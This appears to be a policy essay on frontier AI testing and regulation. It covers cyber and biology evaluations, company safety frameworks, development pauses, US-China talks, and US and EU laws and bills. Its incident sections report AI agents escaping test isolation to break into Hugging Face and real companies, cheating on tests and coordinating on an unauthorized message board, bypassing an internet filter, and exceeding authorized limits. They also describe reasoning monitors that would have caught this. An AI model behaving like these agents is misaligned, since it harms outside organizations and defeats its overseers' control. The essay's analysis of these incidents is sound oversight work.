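Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computer systems that run industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial ones. A regulator would have made a serious mistake by recording that the model "cannot attack industrial equipment".

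In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is more capable. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so that result makes a real improvement more likely.

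Both versions had the same name, which confused people comparing results. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that some published benchmark results came from the weaker version, while participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the stronger one. An approval should therefore apply to one exact version of a model.

Three successes in ten attempts would justify safeguards against misuse, such as limits on who can use the model for hacking. The regulator would not need to wait for a higher success rate, because an attacker can also try ten times. It could warn organizations with weak security to install updates and control access to their networks. The result would not justify telling the public that the model could break into a well-defended bank or power station.

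AISI's tests also show why a regulator needs to know what a score is for. To compare models over time, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) on each of its shorter hacking tasks. This deliberately understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its network simulations, and performance was still rising at that limit. A score from a tightly limited test is useful for tracking progress, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

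### Novices in a laboratory

Written questions test laboratory skills less directly than exercises on a computer network test hacking. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models outperform experts with PhDs at helping to develop protocols for virology experiments, but that doesn't mean an untrained person with a chatbot can carry out such an experiment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that represent parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody showed them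 how to do the work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could not settle whether the models helped. The results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting such an effect four times out of five would require more than 600 participants.

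Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

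Novices may get less from a model than experts do because they cannot recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at the cell task, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped much.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The models dated from mid-2025, and more capable models or better-trained users could change the result. But the trial was in one way easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory.

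A regulator could use this trial to justify paying for a larger one with current models. It could also ask developers that rely on written tests to explain how the scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory, since a high score on a written virology test does not prove that a model turns beginners into competent virologists. The trial would not justify dropping biological safeguards, and keeping the existing ones until the larger trial is complete would be reasonable because the possible harm is so large.

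### When testing causes the harm

Evaluations can harm people not involved in them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped the systems meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

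METR's separate investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). CyberScoop reported that by late August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. When the agents made no progress, many kept going and tried riskier approaches. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. Sol's cheating had made METR's measurement unreliable, but in this case the same kind of behaviour damaged another company.

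OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to know what the models could do. It later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and supporting software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. This is a conflict for a regulator, because finding out what a model can do requires removing restrictions that would hide its abilities, but removing them also makes an accident more likely.

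Monitoring, by contrast, does not have to lower a model's score. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests.

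Monitoring works only if someone acts on the findings. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access and activity on a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company failed to act on several warnings. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

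The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A regulator that examined models only before their public release would have had no reason to look at it. Testing rules would have to cover internal models to prevent a similar accident.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a configuration error left an outside partner's environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026).

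Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000, which would be an excellent record for most software, but companies run so many tests that even rare failures will occur. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, in Mexico Business News, recounts that the earliest incident dated from April and that Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered it until 23 July. The company found all three within about a day and notified the organizations on 27 July. The evidence had been in its records for months, so a rule requiring companies to review their test records promptly could have revealed the first incident much earlier.

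Government testers face the same danger. In August, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards.

A regulator that orders dangerous tests should also set conditions for running them. It could require an independent check that the test environment is isolated, live monitoring, a named person with the authority to stop the test, and prompt notice to anyone the test affects. Deciding how strong the isolation must be is difficult because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it. The safest course is to begin with limited tests and to build isolation strong enough for a model considerably more capable than the testers expect.

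## Do companies keep the limits they set themselves, and would rivals follow?

Developers began publishing limits on their own models before any law required it. A company safety framework is a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards, much like Karnofsky's if-then commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks published by December 2025.

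| What the framework contains | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A plan to bring out the model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so their documents barely fit the definition. Naver, Amazon and xAI describe when they would halt a release but not when they would halt development. But a model can do harm even if its developer never plans to release it, as with the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Few of the documents cover full elicitation, so a model could score below its company's threshold because it was tested badly.

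OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much these documents commit companies to do. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, and drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), giving higher scores for firm wording such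 as "we will" than for "we may consider". Two more researchers then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
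| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

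The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods, and some of the equivalents for AI may not exist yet. This excuses low scores for risk analysis, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, more than low scores for governance, where it reaches 75%, since any company could appoint a chief risk officer or set up an internal audit.

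The ranking deserves less trust than the general picture. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counted things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a threshold it had set far too high.

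The scores on individual criteria are more useful to a regulator than the totals. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But most keep discretion over whether to pause, and senior executives usually make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Anyone with the test results could check whether a company kept a promise to stop when a model succeeds in 20 of 100 simulated attacks, but nobody could show that it had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

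### How the limits changed

A company can also change its limits when they become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. xAI published no model card (a report on a model's tests and limitations), although it had committed to share its results. In August, its final framework dropped the thresholds and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that xAI "may" do so.

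Google DeepMind made its limits vaguer in the same year. One threshold had covered models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. The next version of the policy referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its published policy while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, though, unless the company explains the changes.

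Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already create. Meta's threshold similarly applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum defends this flexibility because a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others carry on. But limits that refer to one another can loosen gradually. Suppose two companies take turns setting their limit 10% above the other's. Although each increase is small, after ten of them the permitted risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

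Under a clause of this kind in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if rivals went ahead without equivalent ones, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". In February 2026, version 3.0 went further by removing the company's promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would now stop only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. As with the older clause, the argument is that a company that stops alone removes only its own share of the risk, and a rival a few months behind will soon build what it held back.

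Critics of such conditions answer that if every company waits for the others, standards fall everywhere. The condition is also least likely to hold when a pause would matter most, because in a close race nobody has a significant lead. Stelling and colleagues do credit Anthropic for publishing its reasons at length. Its old promise may have been worth less than it seemed, since a company can escape any commitment it is free to rewrite. But when Anthropic gave the promise up, rivals and the public lost a definite standard to hold the company to.

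### What made OpenAI stop?

Transformer called its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Within six months, OpenAI had paused part of its work anyway.

A threshold played its clearest role on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This is close to what the framework required. OpenAI also acted on a possibility, which put the burden of proof on the developer. But less than three weeks earlier, it had learned that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, and it is impossible to know how it would have interpreted its test results without that discovery.

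On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The incident was probably the main cause. The company formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with restrictions on its hacking abilities. The threshold changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it, since the framework allows release if the safeguards are good enough.

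A second, broader pause followed in late September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its models had already done.

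The company then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A capability threshold was probably not the reason, because High and Critical describe what a model can do and this result concerned what it tends to do. Still, this is the best example of testing that worked in advance, because OpenAI held the model back before the public could use it.

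Anthropic also paused some of its work alone after an accident, even though six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause alone. When it found that its models had broken into real organizations during tests, it halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to isolate. State attorneys general were asking OpenAI for details by late August, but they were also responding to the Hugging Face attack, so the company faced the attack and the pressure at the same time. In each case, the company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The cases are evidence that developers will sometimes accept a delay of weeks, but little evidence of whether a company would accept a delay of a year while a rival overtook it.

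### A slower pace for everyone

A joint slowdown would remove that fear. The idea had supporters before the autumn, and a letter in July 2026 bore the title *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps:

1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry coordinates the pace of progress.
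3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match Anthropic on evaluators, according to an ANI report on the replies. A rival did follow, then, but on the step that demands least. An evaluator working alongside a company's staff doesn't delay a model unless somebody acts on the findings. Only the second step would slow companies down, and matching a pledge about evaluators does not bring it about.

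Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's own decision to hold back a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If developers reliably delay unsafe models on their own, he is right, and an agreement would only add a burden. But a company deciding alone may give too little weight to harm that outsiders would bear. After the US midterm elections in November, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, speaking for the organization 80,000 Hours, described the companies as "begging to be given this time", which is what one would expect from the care-or-haste game.

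### How fast would inspectors have to be?

The same game shows roughly what verification would have to achieve. Suppose the two developers play it every month. While both are careful, each gets 3 a month. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, after which both are hasty and get 2. Compared with staying careful, the cheater therefore gains 1 a month until it is discovered, then loses 1 a month for as long as the race lasts.

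If the race has the same chance of ending each month, a company does better by keeping the agreement than by cheating as long as there is at least a 50% chance that the race will still be on when the cheating is discovered. With a 10% chance each month that somebody wins, inspectors have about six months to catch a cheat (0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53). With a 25% chance, they have only two (0.75<sup>2</sup> is 0.56). The payoffs are invented, but they show why an annual audit might be enough in a slow industry but useless in a fast one.

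The parties would first have to agree on what to slow. A limit on releases is easy to observe, but developers could continue to train models and use them internally. A limit on training compute would also cover unreleased models, but inspectors would have to know about every large cluster of chips and what it was doing. This limit would still miss progress from better methods, including those that AI agents discover. Outsiders currently don't even know which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training or how much compute they are using, and Wiblin suggests that Congress should ask them under oath.

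Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply some of this if they can see all of a company's projects and report a violation without its permission. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Ruling out a major secret training run would require an audit at Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level, which was not yet feasible in January 2026.

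### Could competition law stand in the way?

Companies that agree with each other to slow AI development may also be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A joint promise to delay better models could look very much like such an agreement.

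Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that an association cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. European Union law is somewhat more permissive. It can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains.

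The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing methods for testing models, or giving evaluators access, restricts no company's output. An agreement not to train models above a certain size before a certain date is much riskier. A public offer to slow down if others do carries a risk somewhere in between, because a court might treat a rival's reply as acceptance. These differences in risk may help explain why the first of Amodei's steps attracted a pledge so quickly, although commercial interest also explains it.

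Companies' safest route is to ask for a law that slows all of them, since US law generally protects joint appeals to government. But President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

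### Washington and Beijing

American law would not bind Chinese developers, so they could keep racing if only the United States slowed down. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month they agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government writes "AI".

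The channel would deal with the danger that, if an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. The summer's accidents made this easy to imagine. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in wasn't an attack.

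Setting up a phone line between the US and China for reporting AI incidents would be easier than building the systems behind it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this. Many countries have not taken the first step. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by people from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

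Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

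The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit, he had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants an agreement only between the United States and China, but an announcement without terms gives developers in either country no reason to slow down.

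The promise about military decisions would also be hard to verify. From outside, a weapon looks the same whether an officer approved its target or a program chose it. Limits on training might be easier to check because large data centres are difficult to hide, but nobody has announced such limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks competition is the obstacle. He sees the United States as ahead and China as close enough to believe it can catch up.

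Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Agreeing on a definition of "incident" and naming an office at each end of the line would be modest results, but the two governments could do both without much trust in each other.

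## What testing does the law require?

In early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States required a frontier model to achieve a particular test result before release. Most existing laws require developers to explain how they test their models and then to test them that way.

China is an exception, although its tests mostly concern what a model says. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a developer offers the public a service that could sway opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, the developer compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and shows that it refuses at least 95% of them. This is a propensity evaluation, so a model capable of hacking into a power company could still pass it.

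Laws on AI testing can impose four kinds of duty. The lightest is to publish a safety policy, which lets the developer choose its own limits. Under an audit requirement, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its policy. Under an access requirement, government staff test the model themselves. The heaviest duty is to get an official's permission before releasing the model.

| Measure | Main duty | Trigger | Tester | If the result is bad | Maximum penalty | Status |
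|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce risks, give access on request | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developer; the European Commission can also test | Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Write a policy, report on each model | Developer signs | Developer and, in many cases, outsiders | Developer promises not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | None of its own | Voluntary |
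| California SB 53 | Publish a policy and follow it | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | Whatever the policy promises | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a policy and follow it | Similar to California's | Developer | Whatever the policy promises | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
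| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | Large frontier developers | Independent auditor | An audit report | Civil penalties | Enacted in July 2026; first duties start in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June | Government access | Developer volunteers | Federal agencies | Advice | None | In effect |
| White House accord | Audit | Company signs | Company and an outside auditor | Left to the company | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

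### Europe

The EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how dangerous a model must prove in testing before its developer has to hold it back.

The European Commission can run its own tests and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission, so officials may discover the danger only when people are already using it.

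The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter comes closer to making release depend on tests. A signatory defines levels of risk by what a model can do, decides which are acceptable, and promises not to go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds them. Outside evaluators also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. But the developer still chooses the acceptable level and can decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

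### The American states

California's SB 53 makes some of AI developers' promises legally enforceable. If a developer promises not to release a model that succeeds in 20 or more of 100 simulated attacks and then releases one that succeeded in 31, the state's attorney general can sue. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is harder to enforce, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, as most already did. A developer may also weaken the framework that contains its promises if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

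The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

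Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but can't do much if the policy itself is weak.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and offered certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, made certification a condition of release. SB 813's legal protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

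### Voluntary rules and a compulsory letter

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Federal agencies use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covers, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

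The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

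The same administration had already used a binding power against a developer. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department acted because of a reported way around the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June, the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

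A finding about a model's safeguards therefore took it off the market, under export rules that contain no standard for AI safety. Anthropic had no published threshold to consult beforehand, and other developers cannot tell what would prompt a similar letter. Such broad discretion also makes it easier for officials to favour one company over another. A law with published thresholds would be more predictable, even if it restricted more models.

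### One model under the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November. The bill would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence agency, before releasing them. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

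Suppose a developer gives the NSA access to a new model on 1 March, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency has 30 days, until 31 March, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days for tests that include fine-tuning. The agency would have about 21, so it would only just have time for these tests if its access worked from the first day.

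If the testers find nothing worrying, the developer can release the model in April. But suppose the testers get the model to break into a replica of a water company's network, and the NSA recommends that the developer use a stronger filter and offer the hacking features only to vetted customers. The developer generally has to carry out such recommendations before release, which makes the review close to a permission requirement.

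Now suppose the fine-tuning takes longer than planned. The NSA extends the review by 30 days, to 30 April, and by then has alarming early results but no finished report. The bill permits deployment if the government misses its deadline, so the developer can release the model on 1 May. In July, the developer adds tools that let the model work unattended for days. If this counts as a substantial modification, the model must be reviewed again.

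The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also rewards them for answering questions slowly. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by starting the countdown only once the NSA has working access and complete documents. Congress could also let the NSA impose temporary safeguards at the deadline if it has found a dangerous ability but not finished its report.

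The review would not cover a model that a company used only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### Two bills that let the government stop a model

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Government review before release | Published policy and audits | Ability to shut a system down |
| Trigger | Models that the Commerce Department specifies | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $100 million of computing; at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |
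| Tester | NSA | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | None before release |
| Government power | Require safeguards before release | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Status in early December | In House committees | In House committees; under revision | In a House committee |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make developers publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit by a firm in which they have no financial interest. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. The government would revoke the licence of a verifier that approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier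 had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. That standard would be hard to check because the expected benefits and the expected damage are both guesses. The people who benefit also may not be the ones who suffer the damage.

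The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are also a weakness. Officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods will probably make a lower computing threshold necessary. The audit rules would apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, so heavy spending alone would not bring a laboratory under them.

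Unlike the NSA review, the bill's emergency power extends to development and internal use. The Commerce Secretary could suspend either if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer's agents could therefore break into other companies' servers without giving the Secretary grounds for an order, if the likely harm fell below these thresholds.

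The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would base government intervention on incidents instead of test results. Incidents would include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Operators would have 15 days to report an incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to restrict the system or switch it off, and could fine them up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company with revenue of $100 million a day might lose more from a shutdown than from the fine, so the department might also have to ask a court to enforce the order.

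The two bills treat government silence in opposite ways. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force while it waited, and the request would count as denied if the department did not reply within five days. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the government did not reply. This difference is reasonable if a shutdown order follows real harm and a review usually concerns harm that may never happen. It is harder to defend when reviewers already have evidence that a model is dangerous.

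Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

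### Should review be compulsory?

In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer welcomed the June executive order but complained that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". A developer can decline a voluntary review when it is in a hurry or expects bad news, which is when a review would be most useful. A compulsory review also applies to competitors, so a careful company does not fall behind them by waiting. After the Hugging Face attack, ten House members from both parties told House leaders that voluntary reporting and companies' internal tests could not protect critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

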